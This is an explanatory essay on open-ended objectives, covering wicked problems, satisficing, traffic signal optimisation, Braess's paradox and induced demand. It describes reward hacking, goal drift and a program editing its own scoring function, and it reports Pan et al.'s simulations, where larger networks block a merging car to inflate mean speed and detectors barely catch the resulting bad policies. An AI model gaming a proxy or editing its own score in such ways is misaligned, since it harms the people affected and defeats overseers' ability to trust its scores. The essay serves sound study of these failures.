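# Open-ended optimisation objectives and how continued refinement shifts goals

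## What makes an objective open-ended?

An optimisation objective is a scoring criterion that a person or machine tries to do well on. It is open-ended if more effort can always bring a better score, so that it sets no point at which the work is finished. A city engineer who sets out to improve traffic flow has an open-ended objective, because however well she retimes the signals, some junction still has a queue that another month of work would probably shorten. Winning a game of chess is not open-ended, because the player has nothing left to do after checkmate.

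People have long pursued open-ended objectives, and they mostly stop because they get tired or the budget runs out. Computer programs can now optimise for such objectives too, and they can keep adjusting signal timings or revising their own code for as long as someone pays to run them. The number a program improves is rarely exactly what its owners care about.

"Open-endedness" is also the name of a research programme in artificial life and machine learning, which studies systems that endlessly produce new things, as biological evolution seems to do. This differs from an open-ended objective because such a system may have no fixed score to improve.

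### Tame and wicked problems

The contrast between chess and city planning goes back at least to *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), which called some problems "tame" and others "wicked". Someone solving a tame problem, such as an equation or a checkmate in a set number of moves, knows when the job is done. Wicked problems, which for Rittel and Webber include nearly all questions of public policy, have "no stopping rule".

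They argue, roughly, that a planner cannot first understand a problem and then solve it, because working out what is wrong with a city's traffic already means thinking about what could be done about it. She has no criterion for when she has understood enough. The consequences of any measure also have no natural end. For example, a faster road may draw new drivers, who need parking, which takes land from something else. So the planner can always try to do better, and she stops for reasons outside the problem, such as a lack of time, money or patience.

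According to the encyclopaedia article *Wicked problem*, C. West Churchman used the word "wicked" in a 1967 editorial in *Management Science*, responding to an earlier use by Rittel. He thought that operations researchers had a duty to be honest with managers about the respects in which their "solutions" had failed to tame the problem.

Rittel and Webber grouped several different difficulties under one heading, though. Besides the missing stopping rule, they held that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good, and that talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems makes no sense without severe qualifications. Those two claims are about whether people agree on what counts as better. It helps to treat that question separately, because a problem can lack a stopping rule even when everyone agrees on the measure.

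### Three properties that people run together

An objective can be open-ended because it has no final state in which the work is complete. It may have no attainable best score, so that more resources can always produce a higher one. It may also have no agreed measure of success. Five examples show how these properties combine.

| Objective | Final state? | Attainable best score? | Agreed measure? |
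|---|---|---|---|
| Win a game of chess | Yes: checkmate, a draw or a resignation | Yes: a win | Yes |
| Sort a list | Yes: every item in order | Yes | Yes, given an ordering |
| Fill a cauldron | Yes: water up to the line | Yes if the score is "full or not"; no if it is the probability of being full | Yes |
| Cut a program's running time | None that anyone can usually recognise | A minimum exists, but proof of reaching it is rare | Mostly: seconds on a given machine and input |
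| Improve traffic flow | No | None in practice | No |

Sorting, for example, has a clear end point. One pass through the list can confirm that every item is in order, and sorting it again achieves nothing.

Filling a cauldron looks like a simple task, but the way it is scored can make it open-ended. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, describes an enchanted broomstick that keeps adding water after the cauldron is full and floods the workshop. Each extra bucket makes it very slightly more certain that the cauldron is full, so the broomstick's score can keep rising after the physical job is done.

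Everyone agrees on how to measure a program's running time, but there is still no obvious point at which to stop reducing it. For a given machine and input, a fastest correct program must exist, because the number of machine cycles is a whole number and cannot go below zero. But few programmers can prove they have found that program, so another week of work might cut the running time by another two per cent.

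Traffic has all three difficulties. Average delay per vehicle, vehicles through a junction per hour, pedestrians' waiting time at the kerb and bus punctuality are all reasonable measures, and improving one can easily worsen another. Even people who share the same aims may fail to settle on a measure. Herbert Simon (1978) described such a case in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*. In 1934 and 1935 he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on what the programme was for, and neither seemed to be after the other's territory, but they quarrelled continually over how to divide money between maintenance and supervising play.

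Simon found that the two managers had no means of comparing the return on an extra dollar spent each way, as a textbook economist would have told them to do. Nobody had a way to measure how spending affected results, and the managers' rough ideas of that relation were incompatible. The public works administrator saw a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played together with adult guidance. They agreed on the aim in words, but this had not given them a common measure, and more data about either activity would not have supplied one.

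An objective can also have a definite end without an agreed standard of success. A school essay prize has a deadline and a winner even if the judges disagree about what makes an essay good. And an objective can involve optimisation without being open-ended. Simon used the example of finding the cheapest adequate diet. Once the food prices and nutritional requirements are fixed, a computer can find the lowest possible cost, after which further effort is wasted.

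Whether an objective is open-ended depends on whether somebody can reach its bound and recognise having reached it. Whether the objective is minimised or maximised also offers a clue. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) open *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* with a saying attributed to the researcher Harry Klopf, that other kinds of machine learning are about minimisation while reinforcement learning (training an agent by rewarding its behaviour) is about maximisation. They admit that this may sound vacuous, since a minus sign turns one into the other. But they argue that minimising a quantity that cannot fall below zero suggests a definite target, such as no error at all, whereas maximising suggests the pursuit of something unknown. This is fine as a rule of thumb, but two of the five examples break it. Running time is minimised, yet no useful program reaches its floor of zero, and a chess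 result is maximised, yet players reach its ceiling every day.

### Why chess belongs on both sides

Becoming as strong as possible at chess is an open-ended objective because, unlike winning a single game, it has no stopping rule. Chess is finite, so perfect play exists in principle, but nobody has computed it and nobody could identify it during a game.

The same change happens when a machine learns the game by repetition. Lu and colleagues describe how a game that ends becomes a perpetual stream of experience if it restarts after every ending. They score an agent by its return, the sum of its rewards over a long horizon $T$:

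$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{t+1}$$

An agent that receives a reward of 1 for each win can earn at most 1 per game, but its total reward keeps growing as it plays more games. It can also raise its win rate as long as it has opponents that sometimes beat it.

A chess program trained to win does not necessarily want to go on winning for ever. *Chess bots do not have goals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. After training, a chess program receives no reward for a win, and it does not bait weaker opponents into mistakes or seek out more games to win. The essay argues that "trying to win" describes the program well among legal moves but badly anywhere else, because many different goals look identical on a chessboard and nothing in training favoured the one that extends to the wider world. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works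 on AI risk, replied that chess programs are safe because they can output only a tiny range of things, and that this is compatible with their pursuing a goal.

Neither side offers an experiment, and one on a chess program seems unlikely to help, since both descriptions predict the same moves. The exchange still helps separate the objective of the game, the objective the developers used in training, and whatever goal (if any) the trained program pursues. Of these, only the training objective is clearly open-ended.

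### Objectives, proxies and two kinds of agent

In the strict sense, the objective is the written or coded criterion used to score a system's results, such as mean delay per vehicle across a city's monitored junctions. The true objective is what the people who deployed the system want, whether or not anyone has written it down. For traffic, they might want residents to travel quickly, safely and without breathing too much exhaust. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the true objective, and mean delay is one example.

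In machine learning, either a designer writes the proxy by hand or a program infers it from human feedback, which may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context; these are the usual sources (*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, 2026). Perfect agreement between proxy and true objective would solve the problem, but *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this impossible in many domains.

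Long before computers, organisations were replacing abstract goals with tangible subgoals whose achievement people can observe and measure. According to Simon, this is one standard way of making an intractable decision tractable. Which subgoal people choose depends on their knowledge, their experience and sometimes their self-interest. In a 1958 study, Dearborn and Simon looked at how executives perceived the problems of a company in a published business case. Those from sales and accounting mostly saw a sales problem, while those from manufacturing saw a problem of internal organisation.

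Optimising a proxy can still lead to acceptable decisions. Simon also worked on a method for companies that face uncertain demand and have to balance steady production against the cost of holding stock. The full problem required too much computation, so he and his co-authors assumed that all the costs were quadratic. Under that assumption, the best decision rule was linear and needed only the average of the sales forecast. The rule was optimal for the simplified problem but, in Simon's judgement, at best satisfactory in the real world, and a satisfactory rule is often all that anyone needs.

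An agent that faces uncertainty needs a way to score gambles, and the standard one is expected utility. The agent multiplies the value $u(x_i)$ of each possible outcome by its probability $p_i$ and adds up the results:

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If utility equals money, the gamble is worth €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the gamble is worth nothing.

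A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon described the maximiser of traditional theory, "economic man", as having the skill to work out which action reaches the "highest attainable point on his preference scale". A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set threshold. Selling a house, an example Simon used, shows the difference. After every offer, a maximising seller weighs the likely gain from waiting for another against the cost of waiting. A satisficing seller decides that £300,000 will do and takes the first offer that reaches it.

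Simon developed this idea in two papers, published in 1955 and 1956, and *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) dates it to the first. He meant it to describe how people make decisions. Real decision makers cannot estimate the marginal costs and returns of further search when the situation is already too complicated for them, so they form an aspiration about how good an option they ought to find and stop searching when they find one that meets it. The idea of building such a threshold into a machine, so that it has a point at which to stop, came later.

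A threshold ends the search only if it stays fixed, and in Simon's account aspiration levels rise where good options are plentiful and fall in harsher environments. A house seller who raises her price each time someone meets it is a satisficer at every step but never sells. Simon even allowed that, in the long run, a chooser with adapting aspirations might end up doing the same as a maximiser who accounts for search costs.

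### Task goals

On Arbital, MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a bounded goal, which he called a "task", as one that an advanced AI can satisfy as fully as possible by optimising a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" fails all three conditions, because it covers every paperclip anywhere and at any future time, and more effort always yields more of them.

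The condition on effort is the hardest to meet, and even a goal confined to one room and one afternoon can fail it. A goal is not a task if there is a series of plans in which each plan takes more effort than the last and ranks higher by the agent's own criterion. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts work that is "accomplished and done" with goals that more effort always fulfils further.

Of the three properties, the definition covers the final state and the attainable best score, but not the measure. An AI could complete a fully bounded task and still deliver something nobody wanted, because whoever specified the task described it badly.

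### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that don't advance the true objective or that harm it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats an example from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its cameras.

Turning this into mathematics is harder than it looks. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they call the first formal definition. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward that an agent can expect under the true reward $R$ if it follows the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, and $J_{\tilde R}(\pi)$ for the same quantity under the proxy $\tilde R$. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

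$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi') > J_{\tilde R}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_R(\pi') < J_R(\pi).$$

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would improve the score on the proxy but worsen it on the true objective, and unhackable if no change would do this.

Almost no useful proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues show that if an agent may choose among all policies, including those that randomise, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, apart from the trivial case where both rank all policies in the same order. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions increase in even slightly different directions, some change in policy raises one and lowers the other. A constant proxy avoids this only because it ranks no policy above another, which makes it useless as a guide.

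This result is strong, but hackability is a weak condition. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful. Mean vehicle delay is surely hackable as a proxy for what residents want, but a city that uses it to retime its worst signals may still leave everyone better off.

Other definitions concern particular situations. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* defines reward hacking as any case where, for some action in some state, the proxy reward is far higher than the true reward. This is closer to the everyday idea of a loophole. Taken literally, though, the definition depends on the units of reward. Multiplying a perfect proxy by a hundred makes it overstate every positive reward but doesn't change the best policy.

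### Three ways a goal can shift

When people say that a system's goal has shifted under continued optimisation, they may have any of three events in mind.

**Behaviour departs from the true objective under a fixed proxy.** Suppose a traffic control program has a fixed objective of minimising mean vehicle delay. At first it corrects badly timed signals, and nearly everyone gains. When those gains run out, the easiest way to reduce delay further may be to make pedestrians wait. *Correlated Proxies* defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one over the situations that some existing "base" policy visits. The city chose mean delay because, in ordinary operation, less delay went with happier residents. A program that optimises hard can create conditions outside ordinary operation, where that correlation is not guaranteed to hold. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement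 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method that developers use to train chatbots on people's ratings, treats this as a fundamental problem because strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy tends to produce poor performance on the underlying goal.

**The goal that the agent pursues drifts.** The instructions stay the same, but the agent comes to work towards something else. A program told to cut delay might, over months, put more and more of its effort into gathering sensor data, which began as a means to that end. Drift is harder to establish than reward hacking because a score is recorded, while a pursued goal has to be inferred from behaviour. People can interpret the same behaviour very differently, as the dispute over chess programs shows. Drift also differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal during training and competently pursues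 it in a new setting, so the error is there from the start. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that Di Langosco and colleagues, who formalised goal misgeneralisation, defined goal-directedness precisely but left open how low the true reward has to be.

**The objective itself changes.** Someone alters the scoring criterion or the evaluator that applies it. The city council might add pedestrian waiting times to the formula, or a program with access to its own code might edit the function that computes its score. The seller who keeps raising her price is changing her objective on a small scale. Such a change can be a correction, as when counting pedestrian waiting times brings the council's proxy closer to what residents want. If the program makes the edit in order to score higher, the change is also reward hacking. In either case, the scores before and after the edit measure different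 things, so a higher score afterwards is not evidence that traffic improved.

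## What happens when a system is set to optimise traffic flow?

Traffic engineers had an open-ended objective long before computers took over part of the work. Boston's Traffic Management Center typically makes more than 1,000 real-time signal adjustments a month and carried out 81 conventional retimings in one fiscal year, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. These changes don't mean the earlier settings were mistakes.

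This is partly because nobody can check all the settings. Suppose a junction runs on a 90-second cycle, and each of two directions must get at least 10 seconds of green. If we ignore amber, an engineer can divide the cycle in 71 ways using whole seconds, and can start it at any of 90 moments relative to the neighbouring junctions. That makes about 6,400 settings for one junction and more than $10^{380}$ combinations for a hundred of them. As with the fastest possible program, a best combination exists for any fixed pattern of traffic, but nobody could prove they had found it.

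Traffic patterns also change. When schools close for the summer or a utility company digs up a road, signal timings that were good last month become mediocre. Some of these changes come from the improvements themselves, because people drive differently when the roads get better.

### Choosing what to measure

A city could score its traffic by mean speed, mean journey time, throughput (vehicles per hour), emissions, safety or fairness between streets. These measures can conflict.

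A driver might be able to cross town in six minutes on a 4 km road at 40 km/h, or in eight minutes on an 8 km ring road at 60 km/h. A system that sends more drivers around the ring road raises mean speed, but their journeys take longer and probably burn more fuel.

Throughput conflicts with waiting times and safety. Whenever a signal changes direction, a few seconds go to amber and to clearing the junction. If each cycle loses 10 seconds, a 60-second cycle has 50 seconds of green and a 120-second cycle has 110, so doubling the cycle lets about 10 per cent more vehicles through per hour. But a pedestrian who just missed the green now waits roughly twice as long, and may decide to cross on red. Cutting the clearance time would also raise throughput, but it gives the last car less time to leave the junction.

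Emissions depend on how far people drive as well as how smoothly. If better signal timings cut fuel use per kilometre by 8 per cent and people respond by driving 10 per cent further, total fuel use rises by about 1 per cent.

Minimising total travel time can be unfair to some drivers, as a simple version of an example from the economist Arthur Pigou (1920) shows. A thousand drivers can take a wide road, which always takes one minute, or a narrow road, which takes $x/1000$ minutes when $x$ drivers use it. Left to themselves, they all end up on the narrow road and spend a minute each, 1,000 driver-minutes in total. A planner who sends half of them each way reduces the total to 750. However, the drivers on the wide road now take twice as long as the others, and any of them could save time by switching, so the planner has to stop them.

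A city could combine all these measures into one weighted sum, but somebody would have to decide how many minutes of delay a tonne of carbon dioxide or a broken leg is worth. Simon's playground managers in Milwaukee didn't have that kind of conversion rate.

### When a new road makes everyone slower

Even when a city agrees on a single measure of traffic flow, adding a seemingly useful road can make that measure worse. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed this in 1968. The standard example of Braess's paradox has 4,000 drivers travelling from Start to End.

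They can go through A or through B. The road from Start to A is narrow, and takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it, while the wide road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, with the 45-minute stretch first. The drivers split evenly, because otherwise some of them could save time by switching, and each journey takes

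$$\frac{2000}{100} + 45 = 65 \text{ minutes}.$$

Now the city builds a link from A to B that is so fast that its travel time is practically zero. The first driver to try Start–A–B–End gets there in about 40 minutes and saves almost 25. Others follow her, and the two narrow roads fill up. Once everyone uses the link, each journey takes

$$\frac{4000}{100} + 0 + \frac{4000}{100} = 80 \text{ minutes}.$$

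No driver can save time by switching alone, since either of the old routes would now take 85 minutes. All 4,000 drivers would save 15 minutes if they agreed to ignore the link, but each has an incentive to use it.

An engineer who tested the link on existing traffic would have approved it, because the first driver to use it does save time. But the engineer would have been wrong to assume that other drivers would keep to their routes.

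Together the drivers optimise a quantity that none of them chose. It is the sum, over every stretch of road, of the travel time with one car on it, with two cars, and so on up to the actual number. Every switch that saves the switching driver time lowers this sum, so the switching must eventually end. In the example, opening the link lets the sum fall from about 220,000 to about 160,000, but the time that drivers actually spend on the road, which is what they care about, rises from 260,000 minutes to 320,000.

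How much this matters in real cities is less clear. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, an extra road can increase total travel time by at most a third (23 per cent in the example). Steinberg and Zangwill argued in 1983 that, under certain assumptions, a random new route is about as likely to cause the paradox as not. Some road closures also suggest that the paradox occurs in practice. For example, traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, and closing New York's 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990 reduced congestion nearby. But a closure can also lead people to stay at home or take the train, so faster traffic afterwards doesn't prove that Braess's mechanism was responsible.

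### Induced demand

In Braess's example the number of drivers is fixed, but real cities have people who would drive if the roads were clearer. *Generated Traffic and Induced Travel* (Litman, 2025) describes congestion as an equilibrium that these people help to maintain. Traffic grows until delays discourage further peak trips. If the city adds capacity, peak trips increase until congestion limits them again.

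Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured how large this response is in the United States. They compared the length of interstate highway lanes in 228 metropolitan areas with the distance that vehicles travelled on them in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Their basic equation was

$$\ln Q_{it} = A_0 + \rho \ln R_{it} + A_1 X_{it} + \epsilon_{it},$$

where $Q_{it}$ is the distance driven in area $i$ in year $t$, $R_{it}$ is the length of the lanes, and $X_{it}$ stands for other facts about the area, such as its population. The number of interest is the elasticity $\rho$, the percentage by which driving rises when lane length rises by one per cent.

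A correlation alone wouldn't show that roads cause traffic, because governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, or in declining cities they want to support. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for factors that influenced where highways were built but had no other plausible connection with modern traffic. They used a 1947 plan of the interstate network, the railway lines of 1898, and the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850. The expeditions, for example, presumably chose routes that were easy to travel, without regard to where people would commute in 1993.

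Their preferred estimate of $\rho$ was 1.03, so 10 per cent more highway led to about 10 per cent more driving. Simpler methods gave 0.86 for comparisons between areas and 1.00 for comparisons of changes over time. They found no evidence that providing more public transport reduced driving, which is consistent with the highway estimate, since other drivers take the road space that bus passengers leave free.

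For a 10 per cent increase in interstate lanes, they attributed 19 to 29 per cent of the new driving to trucks and other commercial traffic, 9 to 39 per cent to households driving more, 5 to 21 per cent to people moving into the area, and at most 10 per cent to traffic diverted from other roads. The lower ends of these ranges add up to only a third of the new driving, and the upper ends add up to nearly all of it.

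Alex Anas, an economist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, thinks the conclusion about congestion doesn't follow. In *“Downs's Law” under the lens of theory* (2024), he objects that Duranton and Turner measured congestion by distance driven relative to the length of the roads, whereas economists normally mean delay. He proves in a series of mathematical models that extra road capacity reduces delay, even after people travel more and the population grows.

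Duranton and Turner disagree with Anas less than it seems. In Duranton and Turner's framework, a wider road makes driving faster at any given volume of traffic, and people respond by driving more. If demand slopes downwards, as it usually does, the new equilibrium has more traffic and somewhat less delay. Delay returns to its old level only if demand is flat, meaning that any lasting saving in time would attract an unlimited number of extra trips. An elasticity of exactly 1 suggests something close to this. But the estimate of 1.03 has a standard error of 0.11, so the data are compatible with anything from about 0.8 to 1.25, and a value of 0.9 would mean some lasting reduction in delay. Anas offers theorems about models and no new measurements of delay.

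Duranton and Turner studied highways, and their result may not carry over to traffic lights. Still, a better signal plan adds capacity much as a new lane does, and some people will presumably use the time they save to drive more. Comparing the weeks before and after a retiming would miss most of this extra driving if people take years to respond by moving house or changing jobs.

### Signal systems now in use

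Google's Project Green Light is a good example of how cities now use machine learning on traffic signals. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* explains that the system infers a junction's existing signal sequence from anonymised phone data, then looks for changes that would reduce delay and idling. Most of the changes are minor. They are recommended to the city's engineers, who can put them in place in as little as five minutes, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). By May 2025 the project was running in 18 cities, including Boston, where it covered 114 junctions.

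INRIX, a traffic analytics company, evaluated the second phase of the Boston pilot with the city. Delay at the retimed junctions fell by 13.5 per cent on average, and unnecessary stops fell by 20 per cent. Using a separate company is an advantage over Vancouver, where Google measures the effects of its own recommendations, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. But the announcement comes from Boston, which runs the programme, and gives no figures for similar junctions that the engineers left alone. It covers only delay, stops and fuel, so a reader cannot tell whether pedestrians now wait longer.

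This omission matters because, as Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reported, Green Light addressed only one variable, the number of stops by personal vehicles. Google Research, however, promises better traffic flow for everyone, including buses and all other road users. Google had deliberately chosen test junctions without complications such as bus lanes, bike lanes, trolley cars and busy pedestrian crossings. That is a sensible way to start a trial, but it means the early results came from junctions where counting only car stops leaves out the least.

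Elsewhere, engineers had to set some lights by hand to give priority to bus routes, which the algorithms ignored, or to keep commuters off residential streets, according to Futurism. Seattle reversed one recommended change because it brought no net benefit. In effect, these cities rely on both an algorithm that counts stops and engineers who consider local conditions it leaves out, such as a nearby school.

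Other systems control the lights directly. San Anselmo in California used an AI-based controller to run one busy intersection in real time, and time spent in traffic fell by about 30 per cent, according to the US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). That figure doesn't measure the effect on the next intersection, which may simply receive the queue sooner.

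On a much larger scale, *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that adaptive signals would cut trip times in China's 100 most congested cities by 11 per cent at peak hours and 8 per cent at other times. These city-wide figures come from simulations, according to Electropages' *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* (2025), which also reports that trip delays fell by up to 15 per cent in Chinese pilot cities.

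Traffic signal control by reinforcement learning is still mostly confined to simulators. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the approach as largely untested under realistic field conditions because earlier studies used heavily simplified signal plans. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) used a full eight-phase plan like those in real controllers. At one simulated intersection, the learned controller reduced average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the direction of travel, compared with a well-tuned conventional system that responds to detected vehicles. The study still lists several obstacles to field use, including the lack of testing under varying demand.

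Traffic optimisation systems on real streets seem to bring moderate gains on a narrow measure, often with engineers checking the changes. They are limited evidence of what a stronger optimiser would do with the same measure and nobody checking.

### Four traffic proxies in a simulator

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this question by training programs on a proxy reward and then scoring them on a separate true reward. For traffic they used Flow, which extends a simulator called SUMO. The programs set the acceleration of a few autonomous cars and had no control over traffic signals. The other cars had simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. For each car it controlled, a program could observe only the position and speed of that car and its immediate neighbours.

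One of the road networks had a ramp where cars merge onto a highway. The other had a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one, with one to four controlled cars among 10 to 20 human-driven ones. The true objective was to keep commutes short and acceleration low, because hard acceleration adds to emissions.

The researchers wrote four flawed versions of this objective, and five more for three other environments. They sorted the flaws into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right factors but gives them the wrong weights. An "ontological" error uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as speed in place of journey time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures only part of the system, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

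The researchers varied how hard a program could optimise by changing the size of its neural network. Depending on the environment, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether behaviour changed abruptly at some size.

| Environment | Proxy | Flaw | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
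|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Mean speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Penalises harm to health too little | Weighting | No | No |
| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
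| Atari game | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Weighting | No | No |
| Atari game | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell under three of the four traffic proxies, and did so suddenly each time. Across all nine proxies, it fell in five cases, four of them suddenly.

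The clearest case is the ramp with mean speed as the proxy. Smaller networks learned to merge the controlled car onto the highway, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. The highway traffic, which greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, no longer had to make room for merging cars, so mean speed rose. Mean commute time got much worse because the passengers on the ramp never arrived.

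### The ramp in numbers

An invented example shows why stopping the car pays. Suppose that 20 cars travel along a highway at 30 metres per second while one car stands on the ramp. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second. The mean speeds are

$$\frac{20 \times 30 + 0}{21} \approx 28.6 \quad \text{if it stays put, and} \quad \frac{21 \times 27}{21} = 27 \quad \text{if it merges.}$$

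A program that maximises mean speed therefore blocks the ramp.

Now suppose that everyone has 3 km to go. At 30 metres per second the trip takes 100 seconds, and at 27 it takes about 111. If the ramp car's whole journey takes $t$ seconds when it has to wait, the mean journey times are

$$\frac{20 \times 100 + t}{21} \quad \text{with blocking, and about } 111 \quad \text{with merging.}$$

Merging gives a lower mean journey time than blocking once $t$ exceeds about 333 seconds. Below that, blocking is better on both mean speed and mean journey time. Holding one driver back so that her trip takes five minutes saves 20 others 11 seconds each, which is a net gain if only the mean counts. Mean speed is a flawed objective because it stays at 28.6 whether she waits four minutes or four hours.

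By the same calculation, the incentive to strand a merging driver grows with the number of cars on the highway. With $N$ cars on the highway, blocking gives the higher mean speed whenever a merge would slow the traffic by more than $30/(N+1)$ metres per second. That threshold is 1.4 metres per second for 20 cars and 0.3 for 100.

This may also help explain why the change was so abrupt. A car that creeps towards the highway still disturbs the traffic, so a program probably gains little by going halfway between merging and blocking. A small network might never find the blocking strategy, while a larger one that finds it would score best by adopting it completely. A developer who had trained only smaller networks would then have seen no gradual decline beforehand. Pan and colleagues make this point about the sudden changes they found in general, and so doubt that extrapolating from visible trends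 is enough to keep such systems safe.

Another traffic test kept the network size fixed and let the program choose accelerations more finely. The proxy reward stayed roughly the same while the true reward fell, so a developer watching only the proxy would not have noticed the drop.

### The other environments

In the COVID environment, a program tightened or loosened social distancing rules for a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. The true reward balanced health, the economy and political cost, but one proxy left out political cost. Under that proxy, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might not accept strict rules before there are visible signs of an outbreak, though a public health official might call it good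 policy.

The glucose case also depends on which objective is treated as the true one. The program gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. Larger networks further reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. Here too, many people would prefer the proxy to the "true" objective.

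Some of the harmless cases are also complicated. In Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies, the researchers rewarded programs for surviving while shooting as little as possible. They used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned them points. But some programs found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

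The Atari proxy that underweighted smooth movement did no damage as the networks grew. But when the researchers trained for longer, a proxy with this flaw first improved the true reward and then lowered it. A "No" in the table therefore means only that larger networks caused no harm, and other ways of optimising harder might still cause it.

### Would a city notice in time?

A city might check its proxy against past data before trusting it. *Correlated Proxies* ran a similar check on the simulated ramp before testing regularisation as a remedy on the same task. When the controlled cars followed a common model of human driving, higher mean speed was clearly correlated with shorter commutes. The correlation broke down once a program optimised for speed. Historical data would therefore have supported the choice of mean speed, because human drivers don't normally stop on a ramp to keep other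 traffic moving.

Pan and colleagues also measured correlations, but used driving data from their own trained programs and from programs at an early stage of training. In most of the cases they tested, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even where optimising the proxy did harm. The exception was the ramp with mean speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative. This probably doesn't conflict with *Correlated Proxies*, because the correlation depends on which driver produces the data, and a barely trained program's driving doesn't resemble any particular driver's.

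Another approach is to look for strange behaviour without measuring the true reward. Pan and colleagues took a trusted program with acceptable results and tested whether detectors could pick out bad programs by how much their actions differed from the trusted one's. They scored each detector by how often it would rank a random bad program as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On the ramp with mean speed, the three detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 per cent. The detectors did better on some of the other tasks, but each scored below 60 per cent on at least one of the five.

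The experiment used small simulated roads with a handful of controlled cars. The simulated drivers follow a rule for keeping their distance but don't change route or leave the car at home, so the experiment leaves out the responses behind Braess's paradox and induced demand. The researchers also chose both the proxies and the true rewards, partly to study failures, so the failure rate of five in nine can't be used to estimate how often a real city's measure would fail. The experiment does show that the same written reward can be harmless with a weak optimiser and harmful with a stronger one. The harm might not last as long on a real road, because a driver stuck on a ramp would report it.

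## Does giving a goal an end point make a system stop?

Giving a system a goal it can finish is a limited remedy for optimising measures that can nearly always go a little higher, such as mean speed on a road. An agent can, in theory, have a reason to carry on after the job is done, and language models sometimes stop before it is done or reach the end point by cheating.

### One more bucket

In Arbital's story of the enchanted broomstick, Mickey Mouse tells it to fill the cauldron by 1 pm, and its utility is

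$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90\% full by 1 pm,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This looks like a task. It concerns one cauldron, it has a deadline, and no outcome can score above 1.

But the broomstick maximises expected utility, which here is just the probability $p$ that the cauldron is full. Suppose the cauldron looks full and the broomstick puts $p$ at 0.999, because its camera or its memory might be faulty. Suppose also that each extra bucket has an even chance of making up any shortfall. Then one more bucket raises $p$ to 0.9995, and after $n$ extra buckets

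$$p_n = 1 - \frac{0.001}{2^n}.$$

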